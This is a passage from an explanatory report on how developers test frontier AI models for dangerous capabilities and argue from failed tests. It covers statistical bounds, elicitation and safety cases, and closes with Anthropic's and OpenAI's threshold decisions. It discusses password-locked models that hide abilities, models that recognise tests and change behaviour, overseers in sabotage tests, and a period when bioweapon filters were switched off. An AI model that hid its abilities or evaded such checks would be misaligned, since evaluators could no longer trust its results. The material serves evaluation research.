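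METR says evaluators can handle a spurious failure by fixing the cause and running the task again, repairing the problem by hand and letting the run continue, or counting the run as a success. It also advises them to develop general improvements on a separate set of practice tasks, so that they don't tune the agent to the test. METR suggests trying the whole procedure on a "password-locked" model, which has been trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. Because the evaluators know the ability exists, they can check whether their methods find it.

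Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, show how common these problems can be. Government institutes from several countries ran two models on two public collections of capture-the-flag puzzles, Intercode CTF and Cybench. On Intercode, they made ten attempts at each of 79 puzzles and found signs of faulty test software in the records of 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's.

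The instructions for one puzzle called a file "encrypt.txt" when its real name was "encrypt.py", and this mistake caused four of ten attempts to fail. On another puzzle, each of the two models failed all ten attempts. The agent couldn't download a file that opened normally in a web browser. An evaluator who saw only those 20 failures might have concluded that the puzzle was too hard.

A fault in the environment doesn't prove that the model would otherwise have succeeded. Seah and colleagues note that the affected tasks could still be solved in other ways, which a stronger model would probably have found. The failures are therefore some evidence that the model is weak, but the evaluator needs to repair the environment and rerun the tasks to find out how weak it is.

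The researchers also removed the models' tool for running Python programs but left Python on the computer. The models usually worked around this, for example by starting Python from the command line, and their success rates fell only slightly. But on Intercode, one model used 13 times as many tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) and the other used 120 times as many. With a tighter token budget, a run that failed because of the missing tool could have been recorded as running out of budget.

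Prompts mattered less in this exercise. Neither of two alternatives to the original prompt significantly improved results, and one lowered a model's average success on Intercode from 56.5% to 50.8%. Two alternatives are too few to show that no better prompt exists.

### Too small a budget

A run that stops at its token limit may have needed more tokens, or it may have been making no progress. In the government exercise, one model reached the limit of 2.5 million tokens in about 81% of its failed Cybench runs. Doubling the limit barely raised its success rate, because the model tended to get stuck on an idea and repeat a plan that had already failed.

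*Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) reported the opposite result. An agent passed one of 48 construction tasks with a limit of 115,000 output tokens, and 32 of 62 with a limit of 230,000. In a small control batch, the instructions still stated the lower limit but the software allowed the higher one. The agent passed all four runs, so the improvement came from the extra tokens rather than the wording. In both studies the failed runs ended at the limit, so the evaluators had to raise it to learn whether it had caused the failures.

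*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) is one of several recent studies that measured how much larger budgets help. The researchers tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, two of them in cybersecurity. On the other five, they raised token budgets to between 10 and 1,000 times the usual level and let models submit an answer up to 999 times. Larger budgets substantially improved results in cybersecurity, mathematics and some other fields, and newer models usually gained more. A fixed budget may therefore become too small to test newer models fairly.

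Allowing repeated submissions improved results on every benchmark where the researchers examined it. Telling the model whether each answer was correct helped most when the model could use that information to guide further search. Many cyberattackers get this feedback from the attack itself, because they can see whether an exploit gave them access. A cyber test that allows only one submission can therefore be harder than the same step in a real attack.

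AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found that about 8% of the British institute's tasks were solved only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found gains of up to 59% on its cyber ranges when the budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens, with no sign of levelling off. If results are still rising at the largest budget tested, failures at that budget do not show the model's limit.

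More computing doesn't improve results on every task. On a medical benchmark, models reached their best results within the usual budget, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*. AISI found that more computing helped most when agents could check their own work, for example by running code. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on Cybench rose with spending, though unevenly, but more spending brought no meaningful improvement on a test of defensive security work.

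That study used a method that any evaluator can copy without doing new runs. It calculated which completed runs would still have succeeded under a lower limit. If the success rate levels off well before the real limit, a larger budget probably won't help much. The method can't be used on a task the model has never solved, because there are no successes to count.

An evaluator can estimate the token budget for such a task from the time a human expert would need. The Decoder reports that across 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks, AISI found that agents' token use grew with human time according to a power law. An evaluator could fit that relationship on solved tasks, apply it to the unsolved one, and add a generous margin.

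Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* acknowledges that testers have no clear point at which to stop trying to improve a model's results, because they could always improve them further. The cautious choice is to put in more effort than an attacker would, though Google DeepMind thinks this is probably excessive. The Frontier Model Forum recommends matching the effort that relevant attackers could realistically make, then adding a margin for better techniques or giving the result an expiry date. Tools released later may allow a model to pass a test it currently fails.

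### The upper bound after zero successes

Suppose the evaluator has fixed all these problems and the model still fails every attempt. Let p be its chance of success on one attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n when n is large

If the true success rate were above the bound, the evaluator would see n straight failures less than 5% of the time. Ten failures give a bound of 26%, and 500 give 0.6%.

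An attacker can often try again. By definition, a model whose success rate is at the upper bound has a 5% chance of failing n times in a row, so it has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in n more attempts. Ten failures in testing therefore can't rule out a model that has a 95% chance of succeeding for an attacker who tries ten more times.

| Failures in testing | Upper bound for one attempt | Chance of success in 10 attempts at that rate | In 100 attempts |
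|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 45% | 99.8% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 5.8% | 45% |

The evaluator should decide how many attempts the attacker could make and what overall chance of success is acceptable across them. To show with 95% confidence that an attacker with ten attempts has at most a 5% chance of succeeding, the evaluator needs 585 failures and no successes. For a 1% chance, the evaluator needs 2,981. AISI's runs of up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, so 585 runs of one task would cost about $5,850, while the attacker's ten attempts would cost about $100.

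Retries matter less when a failed attempt might alert the defenders, as in a theft of model weights, so the threat model should state whether the attacker can try again.

### When 500 failures count as 50

The 0.6% bound requires 500 independent attempts. Suppose the evaluator instead makes ten attempts at each of 50 tasks, and the model either always succeeds or always fails at a given task. The repeats then add no information, leaving only 50 independent results. Even if the 50 tasks were a random sample, the bound for a new task would be 5.8%, almost ten times as high.

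Real results usually lie between these extremes. In the government exercise, one model solved 45 of the 79 Intercode puzzles on only some attempts, and the other did so for 39. A common correction divides the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts per task and ρ measures how similar their results are, from 0 for independent to 1 for identical. If ρ is 0.5, the 500 attempts count as about 91 and the bound is 3.2%.

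An evaluator who has seen only failures can't estimate ρ, because the results look the same whether or not the attempts are independent. The estimate has to come from similar tasks that the model sometimes solves. AISI developed HiBayES, a statistical method for results grouped by task and subject, and warns that ignoring the grouping can make a model look weaker or stronger than it is.

The average over a list can also hide one dangerous task. Even if all 500 attempts are independent, the evaluator has made only ten at any one task. The model might succeed 26% of the time at one task and never at the other 49. Its average success rate would be about 0.5%, which is below the bound, but an attacker who found that task could use it again. An evaluator concerned about a particular step in a blocking set should therefore make many attempts at the task that tests it, rather than rely on a large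 total across the list.

### Estimates from partial progress

When full success is too rare to observe, evaluators can test parts of a task separately. In the milestone method that Phuong and colleagues used in 2024, the model starts each milestone from a prepared state, as if it had already completed the earlier ones. The evaluator then multiplies the success rates to estimate the rate for the whole task. If the model passes each of four milestones 10% of the time, the estimate is 0.1^4, or one in 10,000. Observing that rate directly would take about 10,000 full attempts for each success.

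Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues tested the method on ten tasks that models could sometimes complete, in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (2024). They made 100 attempts at each full task and each milestone. The estimates were accurate for nine of the ten tasks when a full attempt counted as a success only if the model passed every milestone in order. When they counted any correct final answer as a success, as an attacker would, the estimates were consistently too low, and for seven tasks the true rate lay outside the 97.5% confidence interval.

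The estimates were low because models sometimes skipped or reordered the milestones and still reached the answer. Højmark and colleagues had chosen tasks whose steps have a natural order, so they expect the error to be larger in more complex tasks. Estimates based on a single reference solution are riskier still. *Analyzing DeepMind's Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating* warns that they may be many orders of magnitude below the true success rate.

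Another method measures how much help the model needs. At each step, the model writes several possible continuations, and software sorts them from most to least probable. An expert goes down the list and picks the first one that would make progress. If the expert picks the i-th continuation, the method multiplies the estimated chance of success by 1/(i(i + 1)).

Even when the expert picks the model's first suggestion, that step halves the estimated success rate, so a model that needed no help at any of ten steps would get an estimate of one in 1,024. Højmark and colleagues found that these estimates had little connection with the true success rates and were always too low. Expert help is still a good way to discover what a model can do with a little guidance, but the resulting estimate shouldn't be used as evidence that a model can't do a task.

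### What an attacker keeps after failing

Even if the milestones are right, the risk depends on how much progress remains after a failure. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, studied this using a result from Phuong and colleagues, in which two early Gemini models failed all ten unguided attempts at each of four milestones in a task about implementing a research paper.

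Suppose a model had an 8.8% chance of passing each milestone. It would fail 40 times in a row only 2.5% of the time, so this is roughly the highest common rate that the record leaves open at 97.5% confidence. If every failure sends the attacker back to the beginning, the model has to pass all four milestones without a mistake, and its chance of doing so within 100 attempts is below 1%. If the attacker keeps every milestone already passed, the model needs only four successes in total, and its chance is about 98%. (An "attempt" here means one try at one milestone.)

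Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculated how many attempts an attacker could make before the chance of finishing might exceed 1%. Based on the 40 failures, the limit is 185 attempts if each failure forces a full reset, but only ten if the attacker keeps all progress. A programmer working on their own computer keeps nearly all progress, while an intruder whose mistake leads the defenders to close the original hole may have to start again. Builders should record how much progress an attacker keeps after a failure on each path in the threat model, because it can change the conclusion even if the test results stay the same.

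The calculation assumes that the attacker can't skip a milestone, that the model doesn't learn from earlier attempts, and that it would do no better in a real attack than it does when started from the prepared states. The tests don't check any of these assumptions.

### Extrapolating to rare events

An evaluation will miss an event that occurs once in 100,000 requests, but a model may answer millions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated such risks from much smaller tests. They measured the probability that a prompt would produce a harmful answer, rather than recording only whether it did. Two prompts that both appear to fail may have probabilities of 0.1% and 1%.

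They then looked at how the highest probability grows with the number of prompts. They converted each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and found that the highest scores rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts. They make the forecast by extending a line through the ten highest scores in the test.

Suppose the most effective of 100 prompts has a probability of 0.1%, and the most effective of 1,000 has a probability of 1%. Extending the line gives 4.6% for 10,000 prompts and 13% for 100,000. The evaluator has seen no prompt that works reliably, but the trend suggests that one may exist.

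Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, and on questions about actions such as seeking power. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the misuse settings they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while those from a simpler method were too low 72% of the time.

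The method assumes that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, and an attacker who studies the model and adapts can violate that assumption. It is also better suited to testing safeguards than to measuring ability. In the misuse tests, the researchers estimated how often a model trained to refuse would fail to do so. For most of the work, they could directly calculate the probability of a particular short answer. Nobody can do that for a cyberattack that takes thousands of actions and has many possible routes, so an evaluator would have to run the attack many times.

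### Why the bounds stop at the list

A pollster can estimate how a country will vote by asking 1,000 people chosen at random. If a panel of experts picked the 1,000 people instead, the answers would show how those people plan to vote, but no formula could give a margin of error for the rest of the country.

Experts choose the tasks on dangerous-capability lists, often picking bottlenecks, and evaluators drop some that are too dangerous, expensive or hard to grade. These choices can bias the result either way. A list of unusually hard steps makes a model look weaker than it would on the easier steps of a real attack. A list of tasks that software can grade may make a model look stronger, because developers can train models on similar problems. The 95% bound accounts for chance in the attempts but not for bias from the choice of tasks.

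A random sample would remove that problem, but a model that fails every sampled task might still succeed at others. Suppose attackers have 1,000 techniques and the evaluator draws 50 at random. If the model fails all 50, it could still be capable of as many as 56 of the 1,000, at the 95% confidence level. Attackers also don't have to choose at random, since they can try several techniques, talk to each other and keep the one that works.

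Random sampling is more useful within a narrow, well-documented category, such as one type of software flaw, where it can supply the number of failures that Gekker and colleagues did not specify. A builder could draw 59 known flaws of that type at random from a database, and the evaluator could make enough attempts at each to settle whether the model can find it. If the model finds none of them, the evaluator can conclude with 95% confidence that it can find fewer than 5% of the flaws in the database. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 299 flaws, again with no successes. The conclusion covers only flaws like those in the database, and undiscovered flaws may differ.

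### What easier versions add

A task builder can also make several versions of one step, ranging from much easier than the real one to equally hard. If the model fails the easy versions too, its failure on the real step is less likely to be bad luck. If the real step is at least as hard as an easy version in every respect, the upper bound on the model's success rate for that version also applies to the real step.

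An evaluator who assumes a rate at which success falls with difficulty can draw a stronger conclusion from failures on an easier task. If a model fails a one-hour version of a step in 50 independent attempts, the upper bound on its success rate for that version is 5.8%. The real step might take a person 16 hours. If success declines with task length as it did for a typical model on METR's software tasks, the upper bound for the real step is about 0.6%. Testing the real step directly would take about 500 independent failures to reach the same bound, and each attempt would be much longer.

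That figure depends on the fitted curve, which may not suit the step in question. Fithian's reanalysis found that difficulty does not rise evenly with human time, and a long but routine step may be easier for a model than a short one that needs an unusual idea. RAND's item-response method estimates difficulty from models' results instead of human time, but it needs tasks that some models can solve.

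Failure on very easy versions of a task can also mean that the test is broken, as with easy biology questions. METR advises checking for lucky guesses if a model sometimes passes very hard tasks, and for crashes or ambiguous instructions if scores on one task vary widely between runs.

The set of task versions should therefore include some that the model can pass with the same tools, prompt and grader. Suppose the model reliably breaks into a practice server when told where the flaw is, but fails every time it has to find the flaw itself. The successes show that the server, tools and grading work, and that the model doesn't refuse to attack the server. The failures are then much better evidence that it can't find the flaw.

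## Arguing from failed tasks to a lack of capability

Even carefully checked failures are evidence only about the tasks the model attempted. To conclude that the model cannot cause the harm, a developer needs further premises, and if one of them is false, the conclusion may have no support. Engineers in nuclear power, aviation and railways set out this kind of reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) adapted the practice to advanced AI.

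Clymer and colleagues distinguish four kinds of argument. An inability argument is that a model couldn't cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power. A control argument is that it couldn't do so under the developer's restrictions and monitoring. A trustworthiness argument is that the model could cause a catastrophe but wouldn't, and a deference argument relies on the judgement of other, credible AI systems. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move through these arguments in that order, because a model that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some dangerous abilities.

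Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked out an inability argument for cyberattacks in detail. They break each broad claim into narrower ones until evidence can support each directly. They also list "defeaters", which are reasons why the evidence might not support a claim. Together, the two papers yield an argument with four premises:

1. The evaluators have found every threat model that matters.
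2. The proxy tasks are no harder than the real steps, so a model capable of the attack would pass them.
3. The evaluators drew out the model's full ability, and it still failed.
4. The model will remain unable for as long as people can use it.

Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as true or false, but suggest that later versions attach probabilities. If the four premises are independent, a developer who is 90% sure of each can be only 66% sure that all four hold. The other 34% is the chance that the argument doesn't work. This differs from the chance that the model is dangerous, since a model can be harmless even if one of the premises is false.

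### Finding every threat model

Goemans and colleagues divide cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones. For conventional attacks, they want developers to test at least the "easiest" threat models, which require the least sophisticated abilities. Their example is someone without technical expertise who uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. If the model can't help with these, they reason, it probably can't help with anything harder. A developer can support its choice of threat models with work by recognised outsiders or an outside review of the list. One defeater is that governments keep some attack methods secret, so the developer may need help from a national cybersecurity agency.

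This inference from easy attacks to hard ones assumes that attacks that are easy for people are also easy for models, which is often false. The models AISI tested on RepliBench could handle cryptocurrency but failed identity checks, which most adults pass easily. A model might likewise fail an attack that people find easy but manage a harder one that suits its strengths.

Nobody can list novel attacks in advance, so Goemans and colleagues instead propose evidence that the developer monitors how people use the model and how attacks in general are changing. The developer would also show that it has a written procedure for revising the safety case and an emergency procedure for taking the model offline. These measures are evidence that the developer would notice an attack and respond, not that the model lacks an ability. The response could still fail if harm spreads too quickly or if the developer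 hesitates to withdraw a profitable product. If the weights are public, the developer can't withdraw the model at all.

A developer also has to show that the abilities it treats as necessary for harm are in fact necessary. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals of its own. The argument assumed that a model would need both exceptional stealth and an awareness of its own situation. The reviewers found too little evidence that severe harm requires these abilities. If stealth isn't necessary, a model can fail every test of stealth and still be dangerous. The reviewers also noted that the safety case didn't define severe harm. Google DeepMind had defined it in another paper, but the reviewers wanted the company to clarify what scale of harm the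 safety case covered.

### Matching the tasks to the attack

For the second premise, evaluators need tasks that a capable model would pass and a pass mark that separates harmless scores from dangerous ones. The cyber template uses capture-the-flag puzzles about finding and exploiting flaws. A model is below the pass mark if it can't raise a non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice". To set the pass mark, evaluators would ideally have non-experts and apprentices attempt the same puzzles with only internet search.

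Expert estimates are a cheaper substitute for these experiments. Another kind of evidence comes from asking people to predict from the test scores how the model will perform under untried conditions. If their predictions are accurate, the scores are probably informative about performance outside the test.

Goemans and colleagues name several reasons why failed tasks might not show a lack of capability. Commercial pressure may lead evaluators to choose tasks that the model fails, which is a reason to have outsiders check the selection. Abilities can interact, so adding up separate scores may understate what the model can do. Volunteers in an experiment also have different motives from attackers.

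A pass mark based on skill can also miss an increase in the number of attacks. If a model let a criminal attack 100 companies a week instead of one, without making them more skilled, the criminal would still be under the apprentice line. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that their template needs a way to account for larger and more frequent attacks.

### Drawing out the full ability

Clymer and colleagues want evaluators to train the model on the proxy tasks before concluding that it can't do them. People record how they do the tasks, and the model is trained on the recordings (supervised fine-tuning). If it still fails, it probably can't do the tasks, at least by the recorded methods. Failure after reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, is weaker evidence. If the model never succeeds during training, it earns no reward, so there is no behaviour to strengthen.

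Supervised fine-tuning can fail for other reasons. The recordings may be too few or too similar, or they may show a method that doesn't suit the model. Training may go wrong technically, and a sufficiently advanced model might resist it. Clymer and colleagues thought researchers did not yet understand these conditions well.

How hard evaluators need to try depends on the attacker. Goemans and colleagues accept limited effort for threat models with unsophisticated attackers. For the most sophisticated attackers, they want evaluators to keep improving prompts, tools and training until no spurious failures remain and further work brings little gain. They also want an independent reviewer to read the transcripts. Even then, a government might be able to train the model on a private collection of software flaws, and the evaluators would have nothing comparable.

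Poor elicitation can lead evaluators to badly underestimate a model. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* describes a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, flaws that let an attacker write data beyond the memory set aside for it. Project Naptime later gave the same model a better scaffold, and it exploited 71% of the flaws at the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times.

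### Keeping the result valid

An inability argument covers a stated period, which Clymer and colleagues call the deployment window. They want a new assessment before the developer extends the window, as regulators require when a nuclear plant renews its certificate. The model may become more capable during the window if it learns from its users or if somebody builds a scaffold that makes better use of it. If the weights are public, anyone can also train it further.

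Repeated testing after release supports this premise, as do forecasts based on the relationship between computing power and ability. Both are most useful if the weights are secure, because the developer can then withdraw the model when a new result undermines the argument. The reviewers of the Gemini 2.5 Pro safety case found no adequate statement of how long the case was supposed to remain valid. They recommended that a safety case specify which observations would invalidate it.

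If a model fails tasks much easier than the real attack, its developer has a margin of safety against modest errors in all four premises. Clymer and colleagues use GPT-2 as an example of a model that is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Better prompts or a missed threat model would hardly change that conclusion. But if a model fails only the hardest tasks, its developer needs each premise to be almost exactly right.

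### Can evaluators outthink attackers?

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that evaluators must be better than attackers at finding dangerous uses. An attacker needs only one route that the evaluators overlooked.

Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators could manage this in principle when the danger is human misuse, because evaluators can use a version of the model without safety training and train it specifically for dangerous tasks. Evaluators lose these advantages if attackers obtain the weights. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can probably outdo amateurs but perhaps not a government.

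They are more pessimistic about models that act on their own, because such a model might use its abilities better than any person could draw them out. It might also start a task without part of a skill and learn that part along the way, so testing each part beforehand would not reveal what it can do.

Evaluators don't have to imagine every attack in detail if a blocking set contains steps that any attacker would need, because a model that fails those steps will also fail at attacks nobody has described. But evaluators still have to be right that no route avoids those steps.

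*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposed that regulators require developers to identify and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, and to halt development if they can't. This puts the burden of proof on developers, and it would be very demanding in practice because no developer can fully justify the assumption that its list of threat models is complete.

### Can a few examples show a general inability?

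David Duvenaud, who worked with a team at Anthropic on tests for sabotage, raised a different objection in *Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds* (2024). He said it is hard to use a few examples to make a convincing case that a model can't do something. It is easy to invent a task that would be frightening if a model passed it, such as guessing someone's password by looking at them, but a person who can't do that may still be dangerous.

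Tasks can also be trivial or impossible depending on their set-up. A model may easily mislead a novice about a fact but have no chance of misleading an expert, and it isn't clear which one a real attacker would have to deceive. Duvenaud's team also struggled to set thresholds for combinations of hacking, planning and social skills, and couldn't defend the results.

Failing a task is informative when the task tests something that a capable attacker must be able to do. Guessing a password from someone's appearance would be enough for some attacks, but hardly any require it, so it doesn't belong in an argument that a model lacks a capability. An easy task that attackers must be able to do is more useful for this argument than an impressive one they can do without. For example, if a model can't follow a ten-step plan that someone else wrote, that is evidence that it can't carry out any attack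 requiring at least that much.

Duvenaud's team instead gave models large, realistic settings, such as big code bases, so that the test designers didn't have to decide how an attack would work. It measured success and detection over many small interactions, simulated hundreds of thousands of interactions over a year of use, and worked backwards to a threshold. The tests also included an overseer looking for suspicious behaviour, so a failure supports a control argument. It shows that the model can't cause harm unnoticed under supervision, though it might still be able to without supervision.

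*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) goes further in that direction by rebuilding a Google DeepMind safety case around control measures. Its list of unresolved objections includes the possibility that a model recognises a test and changes its behaviour, or uses strategies no human would. Many of these objections would defeat an inability argument alone, but they matter less if the developer also has working safeguards. According to the paper, there is a strong case for removing the inability argument altogether.

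Clymer and colleagues rate the maximum strength of inability arguments as strong, while Barnett and Thiergart say that failures don't provide strong evidence that an ability is absent. The two positions conflict less once we consider how far the model is from succeeding. Barnett and Thiergart's objections barely weaken the conclusion that GPT-2 lacks dangerous capabilities, but they are very serious for a leading model in 2026, which already passes many of the easier tasks.

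### How much failures should lower the estimate

An evaluator can use Bayes' theorem to work out how much to learn from a model failing every task. Suppose the evaluator starts with a 30% probability that the model can enable the harm. If it can, there is an 80% chance that the list includes a task it could pass. If the list includes such a task, there is a 90% chance that testing reveals the ability. An incapable model never passes a task.

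Of 1,000 models that fit this description, 700 are incapable and fail every task. The other 300 are capable, and each has a 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% chance of passing at least one task, so 84 of them fail them all. That makes 784 models that fail every task, of which 84 are capable, so this result lowers the probability that a model is capable from 30% to 10.7%.

In general, if p is the starting probability, c the chance that the list includes a task the capable model could pass, and r the chance that testing reveals the ability, the remaining probability is

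p(1 − cr) / (1 − pcr)

| Chance the list includes a suitable task (c) | Chance testing reveals the ability (r) | Probability that the model is capable after failing everything |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 10.7% |
| 80% | 100% | 7.9% |
| 95% | 90% | 5.9% |
| 95% | 100% | 2.1% |

Perfect testing of the original list lowers the probability only to about 8%, because 60 of the 300 capable models could not pass any task on it, however much prompting, training or computing the evaluator used. In this example, the evaluator would gain more by raising coverage from 80% to 95% than by making the tests perfect.

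For the same reason, running the list again adds little. Even if the second run gives a fresh 90% chance of revealing an ability that the list can detect, a second clean result lowers the remaining probability only to 8.2%. An evaluator who assumed that it would reduce the probability as sharply as the first did would put it at about 3%.

To get down to 1%, the product of c and r would have to be at least 97.6%. If c and r were equal, each would have to be nearly 99%. Few evaluators could defend such figures for biology or autonomy, where there are hardly any incidents to check a list against.

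The starting probability also matters. If it were 60%, the same failures would leave a probability of 30%. Evaluators can estimate the starting probability from how earlier models performed and how quickly models have been improving. A clean result is therefore less reassuring for each stronger generation of models, even if the task list and the testing stay equally good.

Nobody can measure c directly. Comparing the lists of independent panels gives some idea of how much they missed, but c can be higher than the share of steps that a list tests, because a model that could carry out an unlisted attack may still pass a listed task that requires the same general skill. Easier tasks make this more likely. Suppose half of the capable models that would fail the whole original list, even under perfect testing, would pass at least one of several easier tasks. Adding those tasks would raise c from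 80% to 90% and lower the floor from 8% to 4%.

The calculation assumes that incapable models fail those easier tasks too. In practice some would pass, so the evaluator would have to investigate more false alarms. The extra work is usually worthwhile for an inability claim, because a false alarm leads to more testing, while a missed ability may lead to a release without safeguards.

### Anthropic's decisions on known weapons

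In May 2025, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 against its lower weapons threshold, which concerns significant help to people with basic technical training. One test was the 2025 trial of plans for acquiring a weapon. According to a summary of the model's *System card*, Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold, and released it under its stronger ASL-3 safeguards.

Anthropic was no longer confident that Opus 4 wasn't dangerous, though it had not shown that it was. Under its policy, that was enough to apply stricter safeguards. In terms of the example above, the remaining probability was too high, although nobody published a figure.

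Anthropic then had to rely on safeguards instead of the inability claim, and those safeguards had a serious gap. They include classifiers, programs that block answers about biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, these classifiers were off for the company's contractors from May 2025 until April 2026. Anthropic found no evidence of misuse, but Benzinga reports that the incident made the company worry about similar gaps elsewhere.

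The gap affected Anthropic's risk assessment. Its February *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible", and the August report raised the rating to low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by rud.is, describes this as a quiet retroactive change that followed the discovery of the gap. The models' test scores don't explain the new rating. A developer that stops claiming its model lacks a capability therefore needs to test its safeguards as carefully as it once tested the model.

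### Anthropic's decisions on novel weapons

Anthropic has a higher threshold for novel weapons, and there it still relies partly on models being incapable. In the February report, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet help well-resourced groups produce such weapons, and it rated the risk as low "but with substantial uncertainty". The report's summary lists only one safeguard specifically for this threat, which is to keep monitoring what models can do, so the low rating depended mainly on the claim that the model lacked the capability.

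Anthropic then changed the wording of the threshold. The old version referred to assistance for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. Under the new version, a model crosses the threshold if it can stand in for the scarce specialists a team would otherwise need. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but thezvi objects that the new wording covers only the replacement of scarce experts and not other ways a model could help.

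The difference matters for Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic judged had not crossed the threshold, though it called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. Anthropic also thought that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". In February, its case for Opus 4.6 had rested partly on the absence of uplift to such actors. For Mythos 5, it made the narrower claim that the model could not replace the rarest experts.

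In September 2026, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.1, which has since been followed by Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The evidence is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1. The conclusion did not rest on failed tasks, because the model did well on both automated tests relevant to novel weapons:

- In one, the model studied measurements of RNA sequences, predicted how others would perform and designed new ones. It beat the 75th percentile of 57 human participants, who came from the leading edge of the American job market in this field.
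- In the other, it predicted whether altered shells of a harmless virus used in gene therapy would assemble correctly. It did better than a simple application of a specialised protein model.

Anthropic describes these tests as necessary but insufficient indicators of the ability to design biological sequences and predict their properties. Failure would have given Anthropic good evidence for an inability argument, but the model passed, so Anthropic had to look for a missing ability elsewhere.

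In Anthropic's red-teaming, experts rated the model's help from 0 to 4, where 4 means rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. Nobody gave it a 4. The median score from biologists was 2, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time. Of the three chemists whose ratings Anthropic describes, two considered the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and one gave it a 0. Reviewers found that it rarely produced new ideas, misjudged how much detail a laboratory plan needed, and reassured users about real obstacles until they challenged it.

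In one exercise, by contrast, five biologists with PhDs, each working with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to devise a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the five teams included plant-disease specialists. Those teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell them from the others. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. The work was defensive and produced only a plan, but it suggests that the model can replace a good deal of specialist knowledge.

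An outside review of the published evidence agreed that Mythos 5.1 had probably not crossed the threshold, but criticised how much the decision depended on the opinions of a few experts. When the experts are three chemists, one different opinion can change the conclusion.

The review also questioned whether the RNA test gave the model enough resources. The model had one million tokens and two hours of tool use, while the human participants had two to three hours. In a second version, with two million tokens, 24 hours and reports on eight earlier attempts, Mythos 5.1 did better on every measure. The reports may account for much of that gain, so the comparison doesn't show how much more tokens and time alone would help. Anthropic could test this by raising only those two limits.

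The third criticism was that nobody outside Anthropic had checked the weapons decision. METR tested the model's ability to do AI research, but the system card reports no comparable outside assessment of this decision. Outside checks matter more for expert opinions than for automated tests, because readers can't repeat the interviews themselves.

The red teams may also have failed to elicit everything the model can do. They generally used an earlier version with fewer refusals, and Anthropic suspects this version was somewhat worse in the ways that kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. Better prompts and software reduced some of the weaknesses, but gaps in ideas and knowledge remained. Anthropic says even experienced researchers find it hard to get the most scientific help from a model. A determined team with months to practise might therefore get more from it than the red teams did.

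Besides relying on the judgement, Anthropic restricted Mythos 5.1's help with dual-use biology, meaning research that could serve medicine or weapons, as it had for Mythos 5. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* notes that many decisions, like this one, are now made before a model has clearly crossed a threshold, and proposes warning levels tied to how far a model has reduced particular bottlenecks. Outsiders would then know what triggers the extra safeguards, which is now largely at the company's discretion.

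The August report covers models up to mid-July. According to Benzinga, it rates the risk from novel weapons as low, again with substantial uncertainty. The rating has not changed since February, but the models have improved considerably and the claim behind the rating has narrowed.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI has twice strengthened its safeguards before it was sure that a model had crossed a threshold. In June 2025 it did so as its models approached the High threshold in biology. On 7 August 2026, after testing a model then called Astra for a few days, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had Critical cyber abilities. It tightened access to the model, monitored the model's actions during training and testing, and paused internal work that didn't meet the new security requirements.

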